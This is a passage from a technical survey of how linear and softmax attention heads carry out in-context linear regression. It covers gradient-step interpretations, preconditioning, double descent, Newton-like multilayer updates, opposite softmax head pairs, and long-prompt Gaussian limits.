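Their proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between two weight vectors: the head's implicit one and that of ridge regression. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and for this task it is the best possible predictor. It requires the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs. The head's weight vector is only a low-degree polynomial in the inputs, so it can't equal the ridge solution, and a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ turns out to be the closest it can get. For weights $w$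 with unit variance and label noise with variance $\sigma^2$, their formula for the learning rate works out to

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n+d+1+\sigma^2}.$$

With 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, $\eta$ is about 0.66. A rate of 1 would make the prediction correct on average, but the sum over a finite support set fluctuates, so a smaller step reduces the total error.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allowed the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. The best head then applies a preconditioner. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, found the same one. If the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and each training prompt has $N$ examples, the trained head predicts

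$$\hat y = x_q^\top \Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I.$$

The linear reading therefore holds with $M = \Gamma^{-1}/n$. For large $N$, $\Gamma$ approaches $\Lambda$, so the head corrects for the unequal variances of the inputs. For small $N$, the trace term weakens this correction. With variances of 1 and 0.1 and $N = 20$, the entries of $\Gamma^{-1}$ are 0.90 and 6.25, compared with 1 and 10 for $\Lambda^{-1}$. On average, the head recovers 90% of the first coefficient of $w$ but only 63% of the second.

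Ahn and colleagues also studied a nonlinear variant that sets negative attention scores to zero. When the inputs are standard Gaussian and the scores ignore the label slot, a global minimum has the same form as in the linear case. For long prompts, the step is about twice as large because half the scores are zero.

The loss is not convex, because the prediction multiplies the value weights by the key-query weights, so training is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, does reach one, assuming an unlimited supply of training prompts, a single merged key-query matrix and small starting weights of a particular form. These assumptions are probably not necessary, because Von Oswald and colleagues trained heads with separate key and query matrices and ordinary random starting weights and got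 essentially the same solution.

The formula for $\Gamma$ also implies a lower limit on the error. One part of the error falls as $1/n$ as the test prompt gets longer. Another part falls as $1/N^2$ with the length of the training prompts and remains even if the test prompt is infinitely long. A head trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions always multiplies its estimate by about 0.66, so with an infinitely long test prompt its error is 12% of the variance of the labels, while least squares would have no error.

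#### Nonlinear targets

The head computes the same kind of sum when the true relation between inputs and labels is nonlinear. Mahankali and colleagues proved that even if the training labels come from random neural networks, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression problem. Zhang and colleagues showed that a head trained on linear tasks and tested on nonlinear ones comes close to the best linear predictor when prompts are long.

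*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) explains that when labels are a nonlinear function of $z = w^\top x$, the head can learn only the function's linear part. If $z$ is a standard normal variable, any reasonable function of it splits into uncorrelated polynomials called Hermite modes. For example, $z^3$ splits into $3z$, which the head can learn, and $z^3 - 3z$, which is indistinguishable from noise. A label of $z^2$ has no linear mode, so the head learns nothing from it. The labels of a linear classifier, $+1$ for positive $z$ and $-1$ for negative $z$, have a linear mode of about $0.80z$, which accounts for 64% of their variance.

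### Changes in the input distribution

The fixed preconditioner makes the head sensitive to the scale of its inputs. Suppose we double every input in the worked example, including the query, and keep the labels the same. Least squares still predicts 0.48, because its coefficient halves. The head's prediction rises from 0.15 to 0.60, because both the example and the query in each product have doubled. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, if test inputs are $c$ times as large as training inputs, the head's prediction is off by a factor of $c^2$, even with unlimited examples.

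Other changes do little harm. The weight vector $w$ can come from a different distribution and the labels can be noisy, because neither change alters the covariance that the head has to undo. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples, provided the prompt is long.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed whether varying the input distribution during training would help, giving the inputs new random variances in every prompt. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the head must use the same matrix for every prompt. If each variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the trained head's average prediction is only a third of the right answer, however long the prompts are. Prompts with large variances produce the largest errors, so the best compromise is a step small enough for those prompts but far too small for the rest. In their experiments,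 larger softmax transformers did better but also failed when the inputs were large enough.

This failure distinguishes the trained head from least squares more clearly than the head's accuracy on familiar prompts does. It also limits the linear reading, because the same $M$ applies to every prompt but works well only for prompts with roughly the covariance seen in training.

### How much training data the head needs

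The proofs above mostly assume unlimited training prompts. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated what happens with a finite number. In their simplified linear head, the prediction is linear in one combined matrix with about $d^2$ entries, so training is a ridge regression problem. They drew the weight vectors for training from a fixed set of $k$ tasks.

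Let $P$ be the number of training prompts. They let the dimension $d$ grow while keeping $n/d$, $k/d$ and $P/d^2$ constant. Each quantity has a simple reason for its rate of growth:

- The number of examples $n$ grows with $d$, because a prompt has to determine the $d$ entries of $w$.
- The number of tasks $k$ grows with $d$, because the tasks have to cover $d$ directions.
- The number of prompts $P$ grows with $d^2$, because training has to determine about $d^2$ entries.

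Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations, mostly in 100 dimensions, agreed closely with the predicted curves.

One result is *double descent*: as training data increases, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The formula is short when the prompts are very long, the tasks very diverse and the ridge penalty close to zero. With label noise of variance $\rho$ and $\tau = P/d^2$, the error on new tasks is $1-\tau+\rho/(1-\tau)$ below $\tau = 1$ and $\rho\tau/(\tau-1)$ above it. For $\rho = 0.01$ this gives:

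| Training prompts divided by $d^2$ | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

At 0.99 the head is no better than one that always predicts zero. When $P$ is close to $d^2$, the head has just enough free entries to fit every training label exactly, including its noise, but the entries must be very large to do so. With more prompts, an exact fit is impossible and the noise averages out. A stronger ridge penalty flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues saw a similar peak in several transformers, where the number of prompts at the peak grew as $d$ to a power between 1.66 and 2.13. They do not expect it in models that train on new data at every update, as large language models mostly do.

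#### Memorising tasks

To distinguish in-context learning from memorisation, Lu and colleagues measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on the $k$ training tasks. They compared the linear head with an ideal memoriser, which knows the $k$ training vectors and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. The memoriser needs a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to close its gap, whereas the linear head's gap shrinks in proportion to $d/k$ once there are many tasks.

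For very long prompts and plentiful training data, the change is abrupt. The gap is zero when $k$ exceeds $d$ and proportional to $1 - k/d$ when $k$ is smaller. This is because fewer than $d$ task vectors cannot span all $d$ dimensions, so a head can ignore the missing directions without increasing its error on the training tasks. A new task generally has a component in those directions, which the head misses. Adding examples to the prompt cannot recover that component, and in the limit of no ridge penalty the error can even grow with prompt length.

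How much the training tasks vary in each direction also matters, not just whether they cover every direction. Letey, Lu and Pehlevan (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Model for In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, study the match between training and test tasks in linear attention. A companion paper states its conclusion in its title, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025).

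A calculation for unlimited training prompts shows how large the effect can be. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the task vectors have variance $c_j$ along direction $j$, the best preconditioner multiplies that direction by

$$\frac{c_j}{(1+\frac1n)\,c_j + \frac1n\sum_k c_k}.$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the tasks seen in training as well as on the inputs. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, for instance, a head trained on tasks that vary equally in only ten directions has an error of 0.22 of the variance on new tasks of the same kind, compared with 0.34 for a head trained on tasks that vary equally in all twenty. On tasks in the other ten directions, its error is 1.15 of the variance, which is worse than always answering zero.

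### More layers

A second layer can take a second gradient step. In von Oswald and colleagues' full construction, the head also replaces each example's label $y_i$ with the residual $y_i - w_1^\top x_i$. The next layer then computes the gradient at $w_1$ instead of at zero, provided its sums exclude the query token. Applying one layer repeatedly has a similar effect. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a single attention layer with extra tokens that hold successive estimates of $w$.

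The linear reading no longer holds after two gradient descent steps, because the matrix in place of $M$ then depends on the examples, as it does in least squares. The weights are $w_2 = \eta(2I - \eta S)\,b$, where $b = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. Deeper stacks use higher powers of $S$ and come closer to the inverse that least squares uses.

Plain gradient descent approaches that inverse slowly. Newton's method for inverting a matrix is faster. Given an estimate $A$ of $S^{-1}$, it computes a better one, $2A - ASA$. In one dimension, if $A$ misses by a fraction $r$ (so that $AS = 1 - r$), the next estimate misses by $r^2$. A gradient step only multiplies the remaining error by a constant. Starting both methods from the worked example's first prediction of 0.15, with $\eta = 0.5$, gives:

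| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.479 |

Four Newton updates make as much progress as fifteen additional gradient steps. The difference matters most for *ill-conditioned* data, in which $S$ is much larger in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate small enough for the direction where $S$ is largest, which makes progress very slow in the direction where it is smallest.

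Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear transformers with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. A variant they call GD++ matched the models much better. Each layer of GD++ takes a gradient step and also replaces the inputs $x_i$ with $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x_i$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, eigenvalues of 9 and 1 become 2.7 and 0.9, so their ratio falls from 9 to 3 and the next gradient step works better. For a five-layer model, they had to tune a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer of GD++. Its predictions then agreed almost perfectly with the trained model's, but interpolating between the trained and constructed weights increased the loss, although it had worked for one layer.

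The theory is also less complete for deep linear transformers. Ahn and colleagues proved that the training loss has points with vanishingly small gradient at which the model performs preconditioned gradient descent, and others at which it performs preconditioned GD++. They did not show that these points are global minima, or that training reaches them. In their experiments with three layers and five dimensions, training approached such points, and the loss fell almost to zero.

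Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers approximate Newton's method rather than gradient descent. They compared the predictions available after each layer of a trained transformer with successive iterations of both algorithms. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match this progress. The transformers also succeeded on ill-conditioned data, on which gradient descent performs poorly. They also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations using $k$ layers plus a constant number of additional layers.

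GD++ and Newton's method can both approximate an inverse exponentially faster than plain gradient descent. GD++ changes the data at every layer, and the new $XX^\top$ is a polynomial of degree three in the old one, so the degree can triple with each layer. The degree doubles with each iteration of Newton's method, but rises by only one with each step of plain gradient descent. Agreement between layers and iterations is good evidence about the speed of the computation, but it doesn't establish which of these updates the layers perform. Establishing that would require comparing weights or intervening causally on the layers. The evidence does count against plain gradient descent as an account of deep transformers on this task.

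## Softmax heads trained on the same regression task

A softmax head behaves almost like a linear head when its attention scores are small, but the architecture doesn't keep them small, so their scale depends on training. On the regression task from the previous section, ordinary training produces small scores if the layer has two or more heads and much larger scores if it has only one.

### The trained weights

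He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one softmax layer with one to four heads. Each prompt had 40 examples in the joined-token format, with standard Gaussian inputs in five dimensions. The task vector $w$ had variance $1/5$ in each coordinate, so the noiseless label $w^\top x$ had variance 1. The label noise had variance 0.1. Training started from ordinary random weights and ran for 500,000 updates.

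The trained heads all had the same simple form. The attention score ignored the labels and was a multiple of the plain dot product, $s_i = \omega\, x_i^\top x_q$. The value kept only the label, and the head multiplied its weighted average of labels by a number $\mu$. In matrix terms, the key-query product was diagonal with equal entries $\omega$, and the output-value product had one entry that mattered, $\mu$. A layer with $H$ heads therefore computes

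$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mu_h\, \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{\omega_h x_i^\top x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_h x_j^\top x_q}}.$$

Each head on its own is a kernel vote scaled by $\mu_h$. The learned numbers were quite different for one head and for several:

| Layer | $\omega$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 |
| Four heads | 0.13, −0.13, −0.13 and about 0 | 3.5, two that add up to −3.5, and about 0 |

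In the multi-head layers, $\omega$ had nearly the same magnitude in all active heads, the $\mu$ values summed to about zero, and $\omega$ and $\mu$ had the same sign within each head. A *positive head* attends most to inputs that point in the query's direction and adds their labels, while a *negative head* attends most to inputs that point the opposite way and subtracts their labels. This suits a linear task, because if $x$ has the label $y$, then $-x$ would have the label $-y$.

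Adding heads beyond two did not change the prediction. In the four-head layer, two negative heads together had the same effect as one negative head in the two-head layer, and the fourth head's contribution became negligible.

### Why two opposite heads are linear

Write $f(s)$ for the softmax-weighted average of the labels when the scores are $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A pair of opposite heads outputs $\mu\,[f(s) - f(-s)]$. Reversing the sign of every score swaps the two terms, so the output is an odd function of the scores. In the cumulant series for $f$, the mean term and every other term of even order are the same for both heads and cancel. The odd terms double:

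$$\mu\,[f(s)-f(-s)] = 2\mu\left[\mathrm{Cov}(y,s) + \tfrac16\,\kappa(y,s,s,s) + \cdots\right] \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q.$$

The last expression is one gradient step from zero on centred inputs, with learning rate $2\mu\omega$. He et al. call this *debiased gradient descent*. Their trained pair of heads had a learning rate of 0.887, close to the 0.879 given by their formula for the best rate, $1/(1+(1+\sigma^2)d/n)$.

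This example reuses the four inputs from the earlier worked example, $1$, $0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-1$, with the labels changed to $+1$, $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$. With scores of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the positive head's average is 0.596 and the negative head's is 0.397. Their difference is 0.199, compared with 0.200 from the linear form. The mean term adds 0.5 to each average and the second-order term subtracts 0.00375 from each, so both cancel in the difference. The remaining error of about 0.001 comes from the third-order term.

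Cancellation alone does not make the pair approximately linear; the scores must also be small. With scores ten times as large, the difference is 1.37, whereas the linear form gives 2. The second head makes small scores usable. A single head with tiny scores needs a very large $\mu$, which also magnifies the mean term, as in Smart and colleagues' rescaled softmax layer. The mean terms cancel in a pair, so its scores can be as small as training makes them.

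He et al. proved that for a fixed learning rate, the gap between the pair and the centred gradient step is at most proportional to $\omega$, up to logarithmic factors. The series suggests that the gap shrinks even faster, as $\omega^2$, because the leading error term is proportional to $\mu\omega^3$ and $\mu\omega$ is fixed. The same construction works for general linear attention: $2H$ softmax heads can approximate $H$ linear ones if the tokens average to zero. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) uses the same two-to-one ratio in a Gaussian regression experiment, comparing one linear head with two softmax heads, each half as wide.

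Because of centring, adding the same constant to every label in the prompt leaves the pair's prediction unchanged, whereas it shifts the output of a single softmax head. With Gaussian inputs, centring reduces accuracy about as much as losing one example. Unsurprisingly, then, the errors of the trained layers matched both the centred and the ordinary gradient step, and could not be used to distinguish them.

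### Why a single head keeps large scores

For a long Gaussian prompt, a single head's output is close to $\mu\omega\, w^\top x_q$, so its prediction is right on average if $\mu\omega = 1$. The scale of the scores then affects only how much the prediction varies between support sets. Small scores require a large $\mu$, which amplifies the chance deviation of the average label from zero. Large scores put most of the attention on a few examples, so the head averages over fewer labels.

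In He and colleagues' approximation of the loss for long prompts, the squared error from these fluctuations is $(1+\sigma^2)\,d/n$ times a factor that depends on the scale. For a single head the factor is $e^{d\omega^2}/(d\omega^2)$. For an opposite pair it is $\sinh(d\omega^2)/(d\omega^2)$, where $\sinh$ keeps only the odd powers of the exponential. In five dimensions this gives:

| Size of $\omega$ | Factor for one head | Factor for an opposite pair |
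|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 12.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 1.02 |
| 0.45 | 2.7 | 1.18 |
| 0.52 | 2.9 | 1.33 |
| 0.70 | 4.7 | 2.35 |

The single head does best at $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, where the factor is exactly $e$. In five dimensions this $\omega$ is 0.45, somewhat below the trained value of 0.52. Chen, Sheen and colleagues had derived this solution earlier in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024). The pair does best as $\omega$ approaches zero, but at the trained value of 0.13 its factor is already within about 0.1% of the minimum. Shrinking the scores further would barely reduce the loss, which is probably why training stopped there. He and colleagues likewise found that the final $\omega$ depends somewhat on optimiser settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

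Training reaches the small-score solution indirectly. When training on the approximate loss starts from small, opposite weights, $\omega$ and $\mu$ first grow together. In the five-dimensional case, $\omega$ peaks at about 0.57, then falls slowly towards zero while $\mu$ keeps growing and their product settles. The randomly initialised layers showed the same rise and fall.

The gradients also explain the other patterns. Early in training, each head's $\omega$ and $\mu$ push each other towards the same sign. Another part of the gradient changes all the $\mu$ values equally until they sum to zero, because any other sum leaves some of the mean term in the output. Later, the remaining odd terms are smallest when $\omega$ has the same magnitude in every active head.

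The theory does not fully explain why training ends at this pattern. The optimality proof applies to the approximate loss and compares only layers whose active heads already share one score size, and the analysis of the final stage of training is heuristic. The experiments are better evidence that the pattern emerges without special preparation, at least for Gaussian regression of this size.

### How far each solution is from the best predictor

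With $c = (1+\sigma^2)d/n$, the approximate loss gives an error above the label noise of $c/(1+c)$ for the pair and $ec/(1+ec)$ for the single head. The best possible, or *Bayes-optimal*, predictor is again ridge regression. Evaluating the formulas at the experiment's settings gives:

| Predictor | Error above label noise |
|---|---|
| One softmax head | 0.272 |
| Two or more softmax heads | 0.121 |
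| Ridge regression | 0.014 |

These formulas hold for large $n$ and $d$ and give slightly optimistic values here, since the exact figure for the best gradient step is 0.140.

He et al. describe the gap between one head and two as a difference in statistical rate, because kernel regression is nonparametric (it does not assume a linear relation), while a gradient step fits a linear model. For a fixed dimension, their formulas support only a constant-factor difference, since both errors fall in proportion to $1/n$ and their ratio approaches $e$ for long prompts.

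Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, found the same rate with different constants. For noiseless labels in five dimensions, their formula for a single head gives an error of about $19/n$ at the best scale, compared with $6/n$ for the best gradient step. They attribute the advantage of a second head to negative weights. Softmax weights are always positive, but subtracting one head from another can give an example a negative weight. Their two-head example had output weights in the ratio 2 to −1, which leaves part of the mean term in place, so it understates how well two heads with exactly opposite output weights can do.

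The comparison with ridge regression is less flattering than the phrase "nearly Bayesian optimal" in He and colleagues' abstract suggests. They proved that, in the limit of large $n$ and $d$, the total error of the gradient step is at most

$$1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2\,(1+\xi\sigma^2)\,(1+\sigma^2+1/\xi)}, \qquad \xi = d/n,$$

times the Bayes error, provided $\sigma^2 + 1/\xi > 1$. At the experiment's settings the actual ratio is 1.9. But most of the Bayes error is label noise, which no predictor can remove, and above that noise the gradient step's error is 8.6 times as large. If the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the ratio of total errors would be about 11. Like a linear head, a pair of softmax heads cannot invert the covariance of each new support set.

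### Correlated inputs

He and colleagues also trained two heads on inputs whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 at distance two, and so on. The heads again had opposite signs and small scores, but their key-query matrices were no longer diagonal. These matrices were $\gamma\Omega$ and $-\gamma\Omega$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number, so the pair takes a gradient step preconditioned by $\Omega$.

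For a linear head, the best preconditioner is $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the matrix $\Gamma$ from the previous section plus a label-noise term, $(d\sigma^2/n)\,I$. With the chosen correlations, $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$ can be told apart from $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the input covariance, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is exactly zero outside the main diagonal and the diagonals on either side of it. The learned $\Omega$ had small nonzero entries two places off the main diagonal, as $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$ does. The researchers conjecture that $\Omega$ equals $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$ but have not proved it. Still, the result suggests that the softmax pair adjusts for short prompts in the same way as a linear head.

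### Several tasks sharing heads

When each example has several labels, the heads have to be divided among several regression tasks. Chen and colleagues studied the case where each task depends on a separate group of inputs. They started training from specially chosen weights, with as many heads as tasks. Training assigned one head to each task, and each acted as the best single head for its task. The best layer with one head had an error larger by a factor equal to the number of tasks.

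He et al. also trained on two overlapping tasks, where the first label depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. A single head used one kernel for both labels and gave the shared inputs more weight (0.50 compared with 0.42). Two heads formed one opposite pair that handled both tasks and gave the shared inputs slightly more weight. With four heads, each task got its own pair, which ignored the inputs that task didn't use.

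Three heads are too few for two separate pairs, yet the trained layer still approximated both gradient steps. One head was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The idealised weights below, in arbitrary units, have a similar pattern and show why this can work:

| Head | Score weight, inputs 1–2 | Inputs 3–4 | Inputs 5–6 | Output weight, task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
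| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output weights for each task sum to zero, so the mean terms cancel. An input's effect on a task is the sum, over all heads, of the head's score weight for that input times its output weight for that task. For the three groups of inputs, this sum is 3, 3 and 0 on task 1, and 0, 3 and 3 on task 2. Each task therefore uses exactly its own inputs, although every head contributes to both.

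By this reasoning, $N$ tasks need only $N+1$ heads to first order. Separate pairs also cancel the second-order terms, which three heads generally do not, so the shared arrangement depends more on the scores being small. Sharing also makes the heads harder to interpret, because a researcher could not tell from head C alone whether it was positive or negative. He et al. found that the three-head pattern varied between training runs, and they tested only this small case.

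### Prompts longer than those in training

The softmax denominator adjusts to the number of examples, whereas linear attention needs an explicit factor of $1/n$. If training fixes that factor at 1/40, the output for 100 examples is 2.5 times too large.

He et al. trained all their models on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The error of the softmax layers, including the one with a single head, kept falling as the prompt grew, while the error of linear attention began to rise beyond 40 examples. According to the formula for a single gradient step, going from 40 to 100 examples lowers the pair's error above the noise from 0.14 to 0.06 but raises that of linear attention from 0.14 to 1.6, which is worse than always answering zero. The pair's learning rate stays at 0.887 although the best rate approaches 1 as the prompt grows, so about 1.3% of the label variance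 remains as error however many examples it gets.

Further experiments suggest that the division matters more than the exponential. When $e^x$ was replaced with $1+Cx$, $(1+Cx)^2$ or $1+\tanh x$, still divided by the sum, two-head layers again learned opposite heads and improved on longer prompts. Their learning rates, estimated from each function's slope at zero, were between 0.88 and 1.01. The higher values are partly due to the rough estimate. For the squared function, for example, the quadratic term increases the denominator by about 10%, which lowers the effective rate from 1.01 to about 0.92.

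Softmax attention therefore has an advantage over linear attention mostly because it automatically scales its output for prompt length. A linear head that divides by the actual length of the test prompt, as in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, also improves with more examples. When Boursier and Boyer trained and tested one-layer models at the same prompt length, linear attention consistently outperformed softmax, by a margin that narrowed as prompts got longer.

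## Long prompts: Gaussian data and clustered data

With enough examples, a softmax head can compute a linear function of the query even when its attention scores are large. This requires the tokens to follow a single Gaussian distribution. If the tokens form several clusters, part of the head's output is still linear, but the query also determines which clusters the head attends to.

### The limit for Gaussian tokens

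Suppose a prompt's tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are independent draws from one distribution. Write $U$ for the key-query matrix, so that a token $t$ has the score $t^\top U z$ for the query token $z$, and $V$ for the value matrix. As the prompt grows, the sums in the softmax approach averages over the distribution, and the head's output approaches

$$T(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{t^\top U z}\, V t\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{t^\top U z}\,]}.$$

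As in the proof by Barnfield and colleagues, the softmax weights shift the mean of Gaussian data and leave its covariance unchanged. For tokens with mean $m$ and covariance $G$, completing the square gives the size of the shift:

$$t^\top Uz - \tfrac12 (t-m)^\top G^{-1}(t-m) = -\tfrac12 (t-m-GUz)^\top G^{-1}(t-m-GUz) + \text{terms without } t.$$

The mean moves from $m$ to $m + GUz$, so the output is

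$$T(z) = V(m + GUz),$$

a constant plus a linear function of the query, however large the scores are. In the joined-token format with labels $y = w^\top x$ and inputs of covariance $\Sigma$ and mean zero, a head whose keys use only the inputs and whose values use only the labels outputs $w^\top \Sigma U x_q$. With $U = \Sigma^{-1}$ this is exactly $w^\top x_q$.

Linear attention has the limit $V(G + mm^\top)Uz$, which equals the softmax limit if the tokens have mean zero. Otherwise, the softmax limit is the linear-attention limit plus $Vm(1 - m^\top Uz)$. This extra term is the long-prompt version of the difference between the first-order expansion and linear attention.

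### How long a prompt has to be

Boursier and Boyer bound the squared distance between the output for $n$ tokens and the limit, averaged over prompts and queries. Their tokens have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma \ge 1$. The bound is

$$c_1\,\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln n}{n^{\,c_2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the head's weights. The tokens need not be Gaussian for this bound, but without that assumption the limit is generally not linear.

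The exponent $c_2/\sigma^2$ shrinks as the tokens spread out, because wider tokens produce larger scores. The size of this effect can be calculated in one dimension when the tokens are standard normal and also serve as the values. If the query gives scores with standard deviation $a$, the limiting output is $a$, and for long prompts the squared error is about $e^{a^2}(1+a^2)/n$.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Squared error times $n$ | Examples needed for a typical error of 0.1 |
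|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 540 |
| 2 | 273 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 8.1 million |

In the last row, the head has to estimate a mean three standard deviations from the centre, and only about one token in 740 lies beyond that point. About half of the attention goes to those tokens.

Averaging over queries makes matters worse because $a$ grows with the query's length and some queries are unusually long. If $a$ is Gaussian across queries with a standard deviation above 0.71, the average of $e^{a^2}$ is infinite, and the average error must fall more slowly than $1/n$. Boursier and Boyer's proof therefore splits the queries at a length proportional to $\sqrt{\ln n}/(\sigma\|U\|)$, where $\|U\|$ is the largest factor by which $U$ can stretch a vector. Queries below the cutoff contribute an error of order $n^{-1/3}$, up to a logarithm. For longer queries, the proof uses the facts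 that they are rare and that a softmax output cannot leave the range of the values. These queries contribute an error of order $n^{-1/(192\sigma^2\|U\|^2)}$, again up to logarithms. Doubling the token spread $\sigma$ halves the cutoff and divides this exponent by four.

These exponents are far too pessimistic to use as estimates. With $\sigma\|U\| = 1$, halving $n^{-1/192}$ would take a prompt $2^{192}$ times as long. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) prove faster rates in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*. If the queries stay within a fixed radius, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, although the constant grows exponentially with the square of the radius. For averages over all output tokens, the error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is below $1/2$ and depends on what they call the attention horizon, $\|G^{1/2}UG^{1/2}\|$. This measures how large a score two typical tokens can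 have. As the scores shrink to zero, $\beta$ approaches $1/2$. When the scores grow so large that each query attends to a single token, the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ for Gaussian tokens.

In measurements on the language models BERT and BigBird, real text also converged more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. In a second experiment, each query in a BigBird model trained to classify documents attended to only a random sample of the keys. A quarter of the keys recovered most of the accuracy, and doubling the sample added little. Inputs with a larger attention horizon needed more keys.

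### What carries over to training

Boursier and Boyer prove a similar bound for the gradients used in training. If two gradient-flow runs start from the same weights, one on prompts of length $n$ and the other on infinite prompts, they stay close over any fixed stretch of training when $n$ is large enough. By the time the infinite-prompt run has almost reached its final loss, the finite-prompt run has a similar loss, which gradient flow cannot then increase. Under mild conditions on the data, and if the infinite-prompt weights stay bounded, the softmax head's final loss on prompts of length $n$ is therefore at most slightly higher than the final loss of the infinite-prompt run.

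For regression, this lets Boursier and Boyer reuse Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof for linear attention. A softmax head that starts from small weights of the same special form reaches near-zero error on noiseless labels, even when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Chen and colleagues had already proved convergence with explicit rates, but only for inputs with equal variance in every direction.

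The theorem does not specify how long the prompts must be or determine which weights training reaches. The infinite-prompt loss depends only on the product of the score scale and the output scale. For standard Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, the infinite-prompt run ends with a score scale of 0.67 and an output scale of 1.50, and its starting weights determine this split. At finite length the split affects the error, and the best score scale for a single head is 0.45. By He and colleagues' formula, a head at 0.67 has about 1.5 times the error of a head at 0.45. Both errors vanish as $1/n$, so the infinite-prompt loss is the same for both.

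Boursier and Boyer also trained softmax and linear heads from identical starting weights on identical batches. Across prompt lengths from 10 to 1,000 examples, the two sets of weights stayed closer together when the prompts were longer, though this trend was less regular when the inputs were correlated. The linear heads were harder to train. Runs from some starting weights failed, and the researchers had to repeat them with a new random seed.

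Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, apply the same strategy to a task without labels, in which a softmax head reconstructs each token from the whole prompt. The head's values are the tokens themselves, and its score for tokens $t$ and $z$ is $\lambda(\mu^\top t)(\mu^\top z)$, where $\mu$ is a single learned vector. In the Gaussian limit, the best $\mu$ lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the tokens vary most, and the head projects each token onto that direction.

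They also prove more about finite prompts than Boursier and Boyer do. For long enough prompts, the loss has the same kinds of critical points as in the limit, in nearly the same places, so training from almost any start ends near the principal component. At the limiting solution, the scores have variance 1 whatever the data. These scores are not small, so the head is close to linear only because the data are Gaussian. The guaranteed rate is again very slow, with an exponent of 1/145 for the squared error.

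Linear attention's failures also carry over to softmax attention. Barnfield and colleagues studied a task in which two kinds of input share a hidden factor with the label. The inputs have covariance $I + mm^\top$ and their covariance with the label is $\zeta m$, where both $m$ and $\zeta$ change from prompt to prompt. The best weight vector is $\zeta m/(1+\|m\|^2)$, so the head should divide $\zeta m$ by 2 if $\|m\|^2 = 1$ and by 4 if $\|m\|^2 = 3$. No fixed $U$ does both, with or without a softmax.

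### Clusters add a gate

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, replace the single Gaussian with several. Cluster $k$ has centre $m_k$ and contains a share $\pi_k$ of the tokens, and all clusters have covariance $G$. The exponential weights move the mean of every cluster by $GUz$, as before. They also change how much each cluster counts, multiplying its share by $e^{m_k^\top Uz}$ and by a factor that is the same for all clusters and cancels. The output in the long-prompt limit is

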